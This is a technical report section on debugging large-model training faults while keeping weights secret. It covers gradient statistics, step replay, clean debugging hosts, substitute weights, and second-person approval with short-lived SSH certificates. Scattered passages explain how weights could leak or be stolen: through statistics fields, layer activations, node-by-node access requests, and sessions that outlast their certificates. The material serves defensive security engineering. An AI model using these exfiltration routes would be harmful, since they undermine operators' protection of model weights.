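Each weight has one gradient, so a full set of gradients at the same precision takes up as much space as the model itself. Someone with an old checkpoint and all the later gradients could work out the current weights. Activations can also reveal the weights, though less obviously. Much of a model consists of layers that multiply an input *x* by a weight matrix *W* to get an output *y* = *Wx*. If *W* has *n* columns, then *n* independent pairs of inputs and outputs determine the whole matrix, apart from rounding. A debugging tool that saves only the inputs and outputs of each layer can therefore leak the weights.

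### Statistics that fit in 16 KB

Training software can reduce each tensor to a few numbers before anything leaves the node. The gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients, measures their overall size. The per-layer maximum is the largest absolute value in a layer's tensor, and the non-finite count is the number of NaNs and infinities. Storing these three statistics and the mean at four bytes each takes 16 KB per step for 1,000 tensors. The weights of the largest Llama 3 model take up 810 GB, about 50 million times as much.

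In a hypothetical job in float16, the gradient norm of the whole model becomes NaN at step 9,000. At least one gradient must be bad, but the norm doesn't identify which one. Per-layer counts show no non-finite activations in layers 1 to 39 and twelve in layer 40, so the problem began in layer 40 and spread to later layers. If the maximum activation in layer 40 had been rising for hundreds of steps towards 65,504, the largest finite value in float16, the training itself probably caused the overflow. If it jumped in a single step on one accelerator, a hardware fault is more likely.

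Altenbernd and colleagues tested how well such signals reveal corruption by flipping bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training small models on one GPU. Only flips in the exponent measurably affected the final loss. The gradient norm was normally about 2, but some faults in the backward pass pushed it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity. Faults in one calculation of the forward pass raised the largest attention logit, a score that helps decide which earlier words the model draws on, to between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰. The researchers propose repeating the latest step whenever these signals jump, which limited the damage in their tests.

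They also found that faults in the forward pass had little lasting effect. But in *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found lasting deviations when the fault hit the part of the forward pass that prepares the attention scores. Neither group tested a model with more than about 1.3 billion weights, so it is hard to know which result would hold for a frontier model. Xia and colleagues' protection, which recalculates the vulnerable part and monitors the rest, slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. On 10,000 GPUs, that is roughly equivalent to losing 165 to 676 of them.

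Statistics protect the weights only if the operator fixes the list of tensors in advance. The maximum of a one-element tensor is that element (or its absolute value), so an engineer who could request statistics for any slice could read the weights almost one by one. Malicious code in the job could also write weights into the fields meant for statistics. At 16 KB per step, it would leak 16 GB in a million steps, or 2% of the model.

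### Errors that the statistics miss

Some errors leave all four statistics unchanged. When one framework in Amazon's tests loaded the open model gpt-oss-20b, it transposed a square matrix in each of 32 parts of the model. The transposed matrices contained the same numbers, so their norm, maximum, mean and non-finite count were all correct. The run started at a loss of 17.08 instead of the correct 1.48, and the loss then fell as usual. An engineer who knew the correct starting loss would notice the error, but for a new model that value may be unknown.

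Corruption from real hardware is often small as well. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy node and trained the same model on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of every calculation. Healthy nodes gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

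The researchers first compared the outputs of individual parts of the model, overwriting the faulty node's results with the correct ones so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 nodes produced wrong values. In one type of calculation, nearly 3% of the values were wrong on the worst node, and about one in 10¹⁴ on the best. Some wrong values were more than a hundred times too large.

A second experiment compared the gradients and reset the weights after every step. In the worst step on the worst node, the error was 5.1% of the size of the true gradient, and on 12 nodes it never reached 2%. Even the 5.1% error would barely change the gradient norm. If it points in an unrelated direction, it multiplies the norm by √(1 + 0.051²), an increase of 0.13%, which is far less than the norm normally varies between steps.

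In the last experiment they let the errors accumulate. Every faulty node's training loss stayed nearly identical to its healthy partner's, but their weights drifted apart. One node made no errors for 450 steps and then began to drift like the others. Most nodes drifted at about the same rate, however often they made errors, so a few errors may be enough to change the course of training.

That path is not necessarily worse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further for a particular task) on the faulty nodes, most of the resulting models were about as accurate as the one trained on healthy hardware. Their answers differed from that model's no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. On one node, however, the loss spiked near the end of training, and the final model had zero accuracy on its task.

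The study used real faults, so it is better evidence of typical errors than simulated bit flips are. But each model trained entirely on one faulty node, whereas a large job combines one node's contribution with those of thousands of healthy nodes. The pre-training runs were also short and had no loss spikes, so they don't rule out worse damage over several months.

### Replaying a step inside the secure zone

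Ma and colleagues also tried adding check values to the matrix multiplications, a standard way to catch arithmetic errors. This method did not detect the corruption reliably, and they concluded that repeating the calculation may be the best approach.

To replay a step, the training software restores the weights and training state from before that step, loads the same text and runs the same calculations on other nodes. Each accelerator computes a checksum of its results, a short number that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the results changes. A controller compares the checksums from the two runs, and the first mismatch shows where the error began. All of this can happen inside the secure zone with the real weights, without anyone seeing a tensor.

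It also helps to repeat the step on the original node, since a permanent defect can give the same wrong answer twice:

| Replay on the same node | Replay on another node | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same result as before | Same result as before | Software, data or settings |
| Different result | Any result | An intermittent hardware fault, or software that does not repeat exactly |
| Same result as before | Different result | A permanent fault in one of the two nodes; a third node can settle which |

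According to *Gemini* (2023), Google made the whole training system for its first Gemini models deterministic, so that the same inputs always gave exactly the same outputs, and used replay to isolate wrong calculations. It also ran tests on idle machines and standby spares. The report includes no measurements of how well this worked.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes using replay to find machines with silent corruption. In Google's earlier large runs, finding one could take many hours. For Gemini 2.5, the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious statistics and compared checksums from each device, which usually identified the faulty accelerator within a few minutes. It replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these replays revealed real hardware corruption, or about one in every 6,700 training steps. The other 94% were false alarms, but each required only repeating a step, so Google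 could use a sensitive trigger.

These figures don't show how much corruption Google missed, because the system replayed only steps that looked suspicious. Most of the errors Ma and colleagues measured would probably not have triggered a replay. An operator can catch more of them by also replaying ordinary steps at regular intervals.

A replay on a lightly loaded test machine may also miss a fault that appears only under heavier load. In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, a node made errors at every step, but the same node made very few in another experiment, where frequent comparisons kept the accelerators less busy. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) proposes replaying parts of the model alongside the live job, on accelerators that hold the same part of the model in different copies. The accelerators all receive the same input and exchange short numerical signatures, and the system flags any that disagree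 with the majority. This requires at least three copies of the model, and Llama 3's training job had 128. The system marks a checkpoint as clean only after enough replays without a mismatch, because the newest checkpoint may already contain the corruption.

### What an exact replay needs

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In bfloat16, (256 + 1) − 256 gives 0 because 256 + 1 rounds to 256, while (256 − 256) + 1 gives 1. GPUs split long sums among thousands of processors and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Replays on two healthy nodes could then produce different checksums, and the mismatch would look like a hardware fault.

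An operator has to fix this order in every calculation and every exchange between accelerators. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes doing this for all operations in a model trained on tens of thousands of accelerators, so that any step could be rerun with exactly the same loss. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) found identical results in all 44 of its test cases on one NVIDIA GPU, but warns that the same mathematical library may behave differently on other hardware.

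The replay also needs the same inputs. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run designed for outside auditors to repeat, notes that ordinary data-loading software may deliver text in a different order when the cluster's layout changes. The run instead uses a single fixed sequence of text. Each checkpoint records the position in that sequence, the state of the random-number generator and any text left over from the last batch.

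If a checkpoint omits part of the training state, a replay from it can differ from the original run even on healthy hardware, and an engineer may wrongly blame the hardware. In one of Amazon's tests, a resumed run did not restore the optimizer's step count, and its loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%. To catch such omissions, Wen and colleagues compare the state of every rank, bit by bit, just after saving and again after loading.

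The extra computing depends on how often the operator replays and how far back each replay starts. If the last checkpoint is 100 steps old, the software must repeat 100 steps to reach the suspicious one, so frequent checkpoints in host memory greatly reduce the repeated computation. Deterministic calculations can also be slower than the fastest available versions. At ByteDance, engineers test single machines with a small deterministic model and use replay to find faults that involve several machines. Wan and colleagues say that both methods have significant overhead, a problem that grows with the size of the job.

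### Software errors that repeat exactly

Replay on different hardware cannot find a software error, because every node runs the same faulty code and gets the same wrong answer. To find one, an engineer needs a condition that always holds in correct training, or a second program that does the same calculation correctly.

The BLOOM training run, which used 384 GPUs, had an error of this type. Some small layers had a full copy on every GPU in a group, and the copies should have stayed identical. A bug in the optimizer limited the gradients of these layers on the first GPU only, so the copies slowly diverged. The loss looked normal, and the developers did not notice the error for ten days.

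Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built TrainCheck to catch such errors. It monitors small runs of well-tested training programs, infers rules such as "these copies must be equal", and checks the rules in other jobs. A two-GPU run was enough to infer the rule that BLOOM broke. In a test with 20 reproduced bugs, TrainCheck caught 18, all within one step of the error. It identified the exact cause of ten and came close to the cause of the other eight. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm caught two. TrainCheck also found six bugs that nobody had diagnosed before.

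TrainCheck suits a locked cluster because it logs a hash (a kind of checksum) of each tensor instead of its values. The engineer learns which rule failed and for which tensors. But like Alibaba's modified communication library, TrainCheck runs inside the training process, so the company has to review its code too. The published tests used servers with at most eight GPUs, so they are weak evidence of how much TrainCheck would slow a frontier job.

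Two correct programs can produce different hashes if they round differently. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares the tensors themselves instead. The tool runs one training step on a single GPU with a trusted program and the same step with the distributed program. It measures the relative difference between matching tensors *A* and *B* as ‖*A* − *B*‖ / ‖*A*‖, where ‖ ‖ is the same kind of norm as for gradients. To find how much difference is normal, it runs the trusted program again with its inputs changed by about one rounding error. In the published examples, bugs caused differences roughly a hundred times larger than rounding did.

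TTrace's developers tested it on 11 known bugs in NVIDIA's widely used training software. It found all of them, along with three new bugs that NVIDIA confirmed. TTrace took 54 seconds to find one known bug that took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to change the loss by 3%.

TTrace saves complete tensors to disk, which would be a serious leak if they came from the real model. But it starts the two programs it compares from the same newly initialised weights, so engineers can use it on machines that never hold the real weights. It could miss a bug that appears only after long training, when the weights have grown or become uneven.

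Amazon's system, Plumbline, runs a similar comparison with the released weights of a model's first few layers. It reports one relative error for each group of layers, and a company could release that number from the secure zone while keeping the tensors inside. A group fails if its error is more than four times the normal noise. In the cases Wen and colleagues examined, correct runs reached 3.44 times the noise and faulty ones began at 4.35, which is a narrow margin. A person still confirms each problem before Amazon reports it to the teams that use the model.

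### When someone has to see the values

An engineer may have to look at raw values when a new type of layer has no trusted version to compare with. Plumbline could not assess the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for this reason. If the statistics look normal and every replay agrees, but the model does badly in a later evaluation, an engineer may also need the raw values to form a theory of what is wrong. A fault may also depend on the trained weights, in which case a test with random weights will not reproduce it.

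Faults can also lie outside the code that the tools cover. TrainCheck missed two bugs, one of which damaged the state only while the software was saving a checkpoint. An engineer could find this kind of damage by comparing the saved file with the weights in memory. A program can do the comparison, but someone has to write it for the specific case, and it needs permission to read both the file and the memory.

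Even then, the engineer rarely needs much data. In Meta's case of the 32 corrupted weights, a program could have searched the whole model and returned only the positions of the outliers. Their values, if needed, would have added only 64 bytes at two bytes each. An engineer can therefore limit a request for raw values to a small range within one tensor, and a second person can check the request before approving it.

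## Reproducing failures on machines that never hold the real weights

Engineers can solve some bugs only by experiment. They change a line of code, rerun the program, attach a debugger and read the program's memory, perhaps dozens of times. Most of these steps would need privileged access on a node that holds the real weights, but engineers can do them all freely on a machine without the weights, as long as the fault also appears there.

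### A wiped node or a clean host

When the evidence points to one machine, the operator can drain it by moving its work elsewhere and giving it nothing new. After saving the stack traces and operation records, the operator stops all processes, revokes the machine's credentials for the checkpoint store, cuts the power to clear the memory, and erases the disks, which may hold parts of checkpoints. The operator then connects the machine to a test network with no route into the secure zone, where engineers can log in to the machine with full rights.

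Cutting the power can also remove the fault. A hung driver restarts, a wrong setting may return to its default, and a hot GPU cools down. If the node then passes every test, it may be healthy, or the restart may have hidden the problem for a while.

Engineers can instead recreate the fault on a clean host, a debugging machine that never holds the real weights. It runs the same software on tensors of the same shapes and divides the work among its accelerators in the same way, but it loads random or openly published weights. A drained node is not a clean host, because its safety depends on how thoroughly the operator wiped it.

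Engineers have to look for a defective chip in the machine that contains it, but a software bug should appear on any machine that runs the same code under the same conditions. If they don't know which kind of fault they have, they can test the suspect machine and try to reproduce the failure on another at the same time, while the job continues on a spare machine.

### Conditions to match

A test on another machine is informative only if the conditions that caused the fault are still present. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SuperBench*, describe how Microsoft tested GPU servers in its Azure cloud. The tests used the same firmware, startup settings and virtual-machine settings as production, and fixed images kept the other software at known versions. For a training fault, the list is longer:

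| What to match | How a difference can hide the fault |
|---|---|
| Driver, firmware and machine settings | A different driver may lack the bug, and a different clock limit changes the GPU's speed |
| Compiler and libraries | They may choose other instructions or add numbers in another order |
| Tensor shapes and number formats | The software often selects a different routine for a different size |
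| Communication pattern | Traffic takes other links, or no longer coincides with calculation |
| Temperature and load | A marginal chip may work correctly when it is cool or partly idle |

Input shapes can vary within a single job, and that variation can trigger failures. Wan and colleagues attribute some illegal memory accesses at ByteDance to routines that mishandled texts of different lengths. A test whose texts all had the same length would miss such a bug.

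The communication pattern matters. Some Azure servers with NVIDIA A100 GPUs slowed down only when they calculated and communicated at the same time, because the two kinds of traffic interfered in a cache. When Microsoft tested calculation and communication separately, the defective GPUs performed as well as the healthy ones. Temperature had a large effect too. Azure's data centres in tropical areas had 35 times as many defective network links as those at higher latitudes. Even within one rack, GPUs in warmer positions could slow down from overheating, so a node that fails in a hot, full rack may pass on a cool test bench.

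The clean host doesn't need the real text or access to the checkpoint store, and engineers can usually use fewer machines than the real run. The largest Llama 3 model ran as 128 copies of a 16-server pipeline. Two copies are enough to make the software exchange gradients between them, so a small version with the same tensor and pipeline layout needs 32 servers, or 1.6% of the cluster. That is still 256 GPUs, which a company has to reserve for debugging or borrow from other work.

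### Choosing substitute weights

Little published evidence shows which substitute weights work best. Wan and colleagues describe a ByteDance test that uses predefined weights, but they don't compare these with alternatives. This section therefore compares the choices mainly by how each affects the numbers inside the model.

The simplest choice is random weights, as in a model that has not started training. They are good enough to reproduce most hangs, crashes and slowdowns, because a matrix multiplication takes almost the same time whatever numbers it contains. One exception is mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Random weights usually spread the text fairly evenly, but a trained model may send much more of it to some experts than to others. If an overloaded expert causes a crash, random weights may never reproduce it.

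To reproduce numerical faults, engineers could scale the random weights so that each layer's weights have the same mean and standard deviation as in the real model. This requires exporting only a few numbers per layer from the secure zone. But the values computed with these weights may still differ in size from those in the real model.

Random weights may not reproduce an overflow that trained weights cause, even if both sets have the same mean and standard deviation. Suppose each output of a layer is the sum of 16,384 products of a weight and an input, where every weight is 0.02 or −0.02 and every input is 200 or −200. Every product is then 4 or −4. If the signs are random, most of the products cancel, and the sum is typically about 4 × √16,384 = 512 in magnitude. If training has matched the signs of the weights to those of the inputs, nothing cancels and the sum is 4 × 16,384 = 65,536,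 just above float16's limit of 65,504. Real weights are never perfectly aligned with their inputs, but training does align them to some extent, and scaling random weights doesn't reproduce that.

Openly published weights come from real training, so they are more likely to produce unusually large values and uneven loads. They also need no protection, but they fit only the model they came from. If a company's own model has different shapes or a new type of layer, engineers have to test a different model from the one that failed, and the fault may depend on those differences. Amazon's comparison tests, which used the first few layers of released models, avoided this problem because Amazon was studying those same models.

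Whatever weights they use, engineers can also remove layers. A model with 16 layers instead of 126 runs much faster, and each remaining layer can keep its original shapes. But the smaller model uses less memory, so a crash caused by running out of GPU memory will probably disappear. Rounding errors also pass through fewer layers, and the balance between computation and communication changes.

It makes sense to start with random weights and few layers, because that test takes little compute and reveals nothing about the trained model. If the fault doesn't appear, engineers can restore the missing layers and then try published weights from the most similar model available.

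### SuperBench: comparing machines with their peers

Each of SuperBench's small tests checks one function, such as matrix multiplication, copying data to the GPU or sending data through a network card. Larger tests train models such as BERT and GPT-2 for a limited number of steps on randomly generated data. SuperBench tests machines individually first and removes any that fail before testing groups of machines.

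Deciding what counts as a failure is difficult because hardware specifications don't predict how fast a healthy server should train GPT-2. SuperBench derives its standard from the machines' own results. It runs a test on all of them, chooses the most typical result, and excludes every machine whose result is 95% similar to it or less. It repeats this with the remaining machines until no more are excluded. For tests with many measurements, it compares the whole distribution and not just the average, so it can detect a machine that is usually fast but sometimes stalls.

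Over 90 days, Microsoft ran the full set of SuperBench tests on more than 3,000 new A100 servers and flagged 10.36% of them as defective. One test of the network cards flagged 6.04%, while a matrix-multiplication test flagged only 0.23%. Microsoft had no independent list of the defective servers, so nobody could count those that SuperBench missed or flagged wrongly.

Most of the tests measure speed, so a GPU that calculates wrong values at full speed would probably pass them. Speed problems can also depend on the workload. In a separate three-month study of internal clusters, 4.7% of nodes had become slower. Xiong and colleagues ran six common workloads on those slower nodes and found that 21.5% of the nodes were slow on only one workload. An operator that tests a drained node with a single standard model could easily return a bad machine to service.

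Testing also takes machines out of use. In a 30-day simulation, running every test at each new job and each incident took 100.4 hours per node, or 14% of the time. SuperBench reduced this to 7.96 hours by estimating each node's risk from its history and choosing the tests likely to find the most faults per hour. In the same simulation, the average time between incidents rose from 11.6 hours without testing to 262 hours. This 22-fold gain is probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed the full set of tests finds every fault.

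A machine's incident history helps decide how long to test it. In one Azure cluster, the average time to the next incident fell from 719 hours after a node's first incident to 152 hours after its twentieth. Part of this fall is a selection effect, since mostly bad machines reach a twentieth incident. Still, a long incident history is a reason to test a machine for longer, whether it has deteriorated or was always poor.

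### ByteRobust: replaying the job in small groups

ByteRobust uses tests that resemble the failed job more closely. When the loss becomes NaN, it first runs NVIDIA's diagnostic tool and network tests. These are not enough on their own, because NVIDIA's tool detects only 70% of silent data corruption in ByteDance's clusters.

Next, every machine trains a small reference model for one step. It has the same type of structure as the real model, but its weights and input are fixed in advance, so all healthy machines should produce identical bits. One suggested layout splits the work two ways for each of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, which uses the eight GPUs of one server (2 × 2 × 2). ByteRobust removes any machine with a wrong result. No engineer has to log in for any of this. It is the clearest published use of substitute weights to find faulty hardware.

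If all the machines pass, and neither a restart nor older code helps, ByteRobust uses dual-phase replay. It runs the job itself on small groups of machines, because general stress tests would change the pattern of calculation and communication. The replay keeps the tensor and pipeline layout but uses fewer layers and fewer copies of the model.

In ByteDance's example there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and machine 13 is faulty. In the first phase, ByteRobust groups neighbouring machines in fours, and the group with machines 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. In the second phase, it groups machines whose numbers are six apart. The group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails, and only machine 13 is in both failing groups.

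In general, with *n* groups of *m* machines, machine *x* belongs to group ⌊*x*/*m*⌋ (*x* divided by *m*, rounded down) in the first phase and to group *x* mod *n* (the remainder after dividing *x* by *n*) in the second. The two failed groups share exactly one machine as long as *m* is no larger than *n*. Splitting 1,200 machines into groups of eight gives 150 groups, so two phases are still enough if all the groups run at the same time.

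The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is typical of silent data corruption. If two were faulty, two groups could fail in each phase, leaving up to four suspects. A bad connection between two neighbouring machines might show up only in the first phase, because the second phase separates them.

Few failures get as far as dual-phase replay, and Wan and colleagues don't report how often it found the right machine. They report that in NaN cases, the time from locating the fault to a successful restart averaged 4,289 seconds (71 minutes), with a maximum of 7,200 seconds. These times may include several kinds of test, not just replay. If all 9,600 GPUs of a job were idle for the average time, the job would lose about 11,400 GPU-hours.

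Wan and colleagues also don't specify which weights the replay loads. Because the replay removes layers, it probably doesn't need the trained weights. An operator could therefore clear the machines' memory and load substitute weights before the replay starts, and engineers could then inspect the failing group directly.

### How long to test for an intermittent fault

A short test can easily miss a fault that appears only occasionally. Suppose that a fault appears on average once in 100 hours of load, at random and at a constant rate. The probability of seeing no fault in *T* hours is exp(−*T*/100), so the probability of seeing at least one is

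1 − exp(−*T*/100).

A 24-hour test therefore has a 21% chance of revealing the fault, and a 100-hour test has a 63% chance. To have a 95% chance, the engineer needs exp(−*T*/100) = 0.05, which gives *T* = −100 × ln 0.05, or about 300 hours (twelve and a half days). A 99% chance takes about 460 hours.

A test must generally run for three times the average interval between faults to give 95% confidence of catching one. An eight-hour overnight test is therefore long enough only for faults that appear, on average, at least once every 2.7 hours. This helps explain why ByteDance needed several days of stress tests to find the two defective machines behind its evaluation hang.

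A clean result is still some evidence against a fault. If an engineer initially thinks a node has a 50% chance of having the 100-hour fault, then 100 hours without an error should lower that estimate to 27%, and 300 hours should lower it to about 5%.

Adding machines shortens the test only if they all share the fault. If a software bug appears once per 100 hours on each node, 30 clean hosts can complete a test of 300 node-hours in ten hours. But if the fault is in one chip, the other 29 machines don't help, and the engineer has to wait the full 300 hours or find a way to provoke the fault more often. If extra heat made it four times as frequent, 75 hours would be enough, though a test harsher than normal use may also make a healthy chip fail.

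Dual-phase replay works poorly for rare faults because the fault has to appear in both phases. If each phase lasts one hour, a fault that occurs on average once every 100 hours has a 1% chance of appearing in each phase and about a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in both. Replay works best for faults that appear on nearly every attempt.

For rare faults, replacing the suspect machines and testing them in the background disrupts training less than stopping the job to test them. Testing eight servers for 300 hours uses 19,200 GPU-hours, the same as stopping a 9,600-GPU job for two hours. But the background test doesn't delay the job, as long as the operator has enough spares to manage without the eight servers for almost two weeks.

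### Faults that do not reappear

The 300-hour calculation holds only if the test provokes the fault as often as the job did. If the test lacks the cause, such as a particular set of numbers, it won't reproduce the fault however long it runs. ByteDance once had a GPU whose errors depended on the data type and did not occur reliably in repeated runs.

Scale is another common obstacle. Wan and colleagues warn that small tests often miss errors in new training code because they fail to simulate production. Machines can also be arranged to communicate in far more ways than anyone can test. In one common form of all-reduce, the machines pass data around a ring, and Xiong and colleagues point out that *n* machines can form *n*! rings, which is more than 3.6 million for ten machines. A defective link may cause trouble only in rings of a certain size and order.

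Other faults depend on timing. GPUs work through their queues without waiting for the CPU, and some networks choose a different route for each transfer, so a program's operations may run in a slightly different order each time. Debugging tools can change this order. A common setting makes the CPU wait for each GPU operation to finish before launching the next. If two operations interfere only when they overlap, this setting prevents the fault the engineer is trying to observe.

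Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes several of these problems in detail. It covers serving, where a finished model answers users, rather than training. But serving a large model also involves dividing it among many accelerators and compiling code for them, so similar bugs can occur in both.

Between August and early September 2025, three faults made answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. The first sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. A test on a single server would not have reproduced this fault, because the error was in the choice of server. The second was a configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips, which sometimes made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters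 into English answers.

The third fault was in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code for TPUs. To choose each word, the software runs an operation that quickly finds the most probable candidates. The compiler bug sometimes made this operation return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes (the number of requests handled together) and model configurations. A workaround for a different problem had hidden the bug since December 2024, until engineers removed it.

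The bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on the surrounding operations and on whether debugging tools were on. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. Engineers eventually wrote a short program that triggered the bug and shared it with the compiler's developers. The program gave correct results on ordinary CPUs, so a clean host would have needed the right type of processor to reproduce the bug.

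Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 despite extensive investigation. It reverted the change on Sonnet 4 anyway. The operator of a training job can also revert a change, as ByteRobust does when it restores older code, and look for the cause later.

Access rules also slowed the investigation. To protect privacy, Anthropic restricts when engineers may read users' conversations, and this kept them from examining the requests they needed to reproduce the bugs. The rules cover conversations rather than weights, and the postmortem gives no estimate of the delay. Still, it is rare public evidence from an AI company that access limits can make a fault harder to reproduce.

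### What a clean host still contains

A clean host has no real weights, but it has the training code, the configuration and the model's tensor shapes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, calls the valuable knowledge in such material "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques, methods and design know-how that improve AI systems. A thief with enough computing power, data and staff can use a better training method for several generations of models, whereas stolen weights provide only one finished model.

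Insights can also be much smaller than weights. A short configuration file could fit in a single 10 KB reply, so limits on output do little to protect a clean host's secrets. The company still has to control who can log in to the host and what they can copy from it.

These controls can be less strict than those for the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for insights, parallel to RAND's levels for weights, and suggest that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. Even level 2 requires that only the teams that need sensitive research can see it. The levels draw on the judgements of 20 experts and a literature review, so they can guide planning but do not show which controls work.

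At level 3, the software assembles sensitive components only when a job needs them, then removes them or restricts access. Administrators get temporary rights, and the operator securely erases old storage. At level 4, the operating system or the layer beneath it separates projects so that even a privileged user in one cannot attach a debugger to a program in another. This limits what a dishonest engineer could learn, but it also makes bugs harder to reproduce when they appear only if two projects' code runs together.

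A company can also put less on the clean host. An engineer investigating a hang needs the tensor shapes and the communication code, but usually not the learning-rate schedule or the mixture of training texts, so the company can replace that schedule and mixture with published examples.

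## Approval by a second person and credentials that expire

Sometimes an engineer has to log in to a node that holds real weights, because a fault may depend on the trained weights or on something in one machine's memory that a restart would erase, and the reviewed diagnostic commands may not cover it. Under multi-party approval, at least one other person has to agree before the engineer gets access. That access expires automatically after a set time.

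### One grant from request to expiry

Suppose a job on 2,048 servers hangs at 02:00. The monitoring software opens a ticket, and the operation records point to a stalled process on node 412. None of the reviewed commands can examine the stall, so at 02:15 the engineer on duty asks an approval service for access. The request lists the ticket, the node, a plain-language reason, a duration of 30 minutes, and a role called "diagnose" that can inspect processes but not change the system.

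The service asks the engineer to touch a hardware security key, a small device that holds a secret and uses it to answer login requests. An attacker can trick people into typing a password into a fake login page. A hardware key checks that the site is real before answering, so a fake page gets nothing the attacker can use, according to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*. OpenAI's staff already use such keys internally, according to the same article.

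The service then pages everyone who may approve access to that node, except the engineer who asked. A colleague checks the request against the ticket to confirm that the node and role fit the fault, then approves it at 02:35 with their own hardware key. The service issues a certificate, a signed file that the node will accept as proof of permission. The engineer logs in at 02:37 through a proxy that records the session. At 03:05 the proxy closes the connection, and the operator wipes the node before it is used again.

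Neither the engineer nor the approver had access to node 412 at 02:00 or at 03:06. A thief who stole the engineer's laptop the next afternoon would find no working login for the node on it.

### How a short-lived SSH certificate works

SSH is the standard program for logging in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. In the simplest setup, an engineer creates two linked keys and keeps the private one secret, and an administrator copies the public one to every server the engineer may use. Each server then admits anyone who can prove that they hold the private key. This is standing access, because it lasts until somebody deletes the public key from the server. With 2,048 nodes, an administrator will eventually miss a server when removing a key.

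With certificates, the nodes don't store any engineer's key. Each node stores only the public key of a certificate authority, a service whose signature it trusts. After an approval, the authority signs a file that contains the engineer's public key and a set of limits. For the request above, the file might contain the following:

| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Key ID | The engineer's name, the ticket number and the approval number | The node writes it to its log at login |
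| Principal (the name the holder may log in under) | node-412-diagnose | Only node 412 accepts this name, and only for the "diagnose" account |
| Validity | 02:35 to 02:45 | The node refuses a login before or after these times |
| Source address | The proxy | A login from anywhere else fails |
| Forced command | None | The engineer gets a shell; a stricter grant would name one command here |

The certificate is useless without the matching private key. If that key never leaves the hardware device, a thief needs the device as well. The certificate only needs to last long enough for the engineer to log in, so this one is valid for ten minutes even though the engineer asked for thirty.

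A short lifetime also makes certificates easier to revoke. To revoke a certificate that lasts a year, the operator has to send every node a list of revoked certificates and keep each copy up to date. A ten-minute certificate will usually expire before such a list arrives. However, each node checks the expiry time against its own clock, so the nodes need a trusted source of time. Otherwise, anyone who can set a node's clock back can make it accept an old certificate.

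### Sessions that outlast the certificate

SSH checks the certificate when the engineer logs in and doesn't normally check it again. The certificate in the example expires at 02:45, but the session that began at 02:37 would stay open until someone closed it, possibly days later. SSH can also open more shells over an existing connection without another login. Someone who took over the engineer's laptop could keep using that connection long after the grant ended.

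The operator therefore needs a separate limit on the session. The proxy is a good place to enforce this limit because it carries every connection and can cut this one at 03:05, whatever is happening on the node. The node should also stop any programs the session started, since those left in the background can keep running after the session ends.

If the role includes administrator rights, the engineer can make changes that remain after both limits take effect, such as adding their own public key to the node, creating another account, or replacing the certificate authority's public key with one they control. After a session with administrator rights, the safest course is to rebuild the node from a known copy of its software, which causes little disruption if the node has already left the job.

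Expiry also does little to stop someone from copying the weights during the session. A node in the Llama 3 cluster held about 51 GB of them. Sending that much in 30 minutes takes 28 MB per second, which a data-centre network can easily handle. Preventing such copying requires an egress limit, which caps how fast data may leave the secure zone.

### Limiting a grant to a ticket, a node or a command

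An approval service can reject any request that doesn't refer to an open ticket, and it can end the grant when the ticket closes. This works better if the monitoring software opened the ticket, because someone with a stolen account could write a ticket about an invented fault and then request access to fix it.

SSH certificates have no field for the server's name, but the operator can limit a certificate to one node by having each node accept a different principal. This restriction protects the weights only if someone also reviews each person's requests together. To copy the whole Llama 3 model, a thief could request access to one node from each of the 16 pipeline stages over several weeks, each time with a plausible reason, and different approvers might grant all 16 requests. The service should therefore show the approver which other nodes the person has recently used.

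The forced command is the tightest limit because the node runs only the command named in the certificate, whatever the engineer types. This is much like the reviewed diagnostic commands that a proxy can offer. The limit can fail if the named command can start other programs. Many text editors and debuggers can open a shell, so a grant for one of them may allow everything the account can do.

Narrow grants also cause delays. If the engineer finds the fault is on node 413 instead, they have to make a new request and wait again. A company can reduce the delay by keeping the same approver available until the session ends, since that person already understands the problem.

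### What Anthropic and OpenAI have described

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) was an early public call for a design in which nobody has persistent access to production-critical environments, and employees must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. It recommended this for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. It also said that major technology companies already used the pattern widely and that new AI companies without large budgets could adopt it too. Anthropic was still implementing it at the time.

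In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) added more detail, including a prompt from a hardware key, the smallest possible set of permissions, and research tools that work without direct access to the weights. By May 2025 the company had a working system, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls two-party control. Any employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical key, give a justification and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. The timing of the approval matters because if a manager could approve a year of access in advance, the employee would effectively have standing access.

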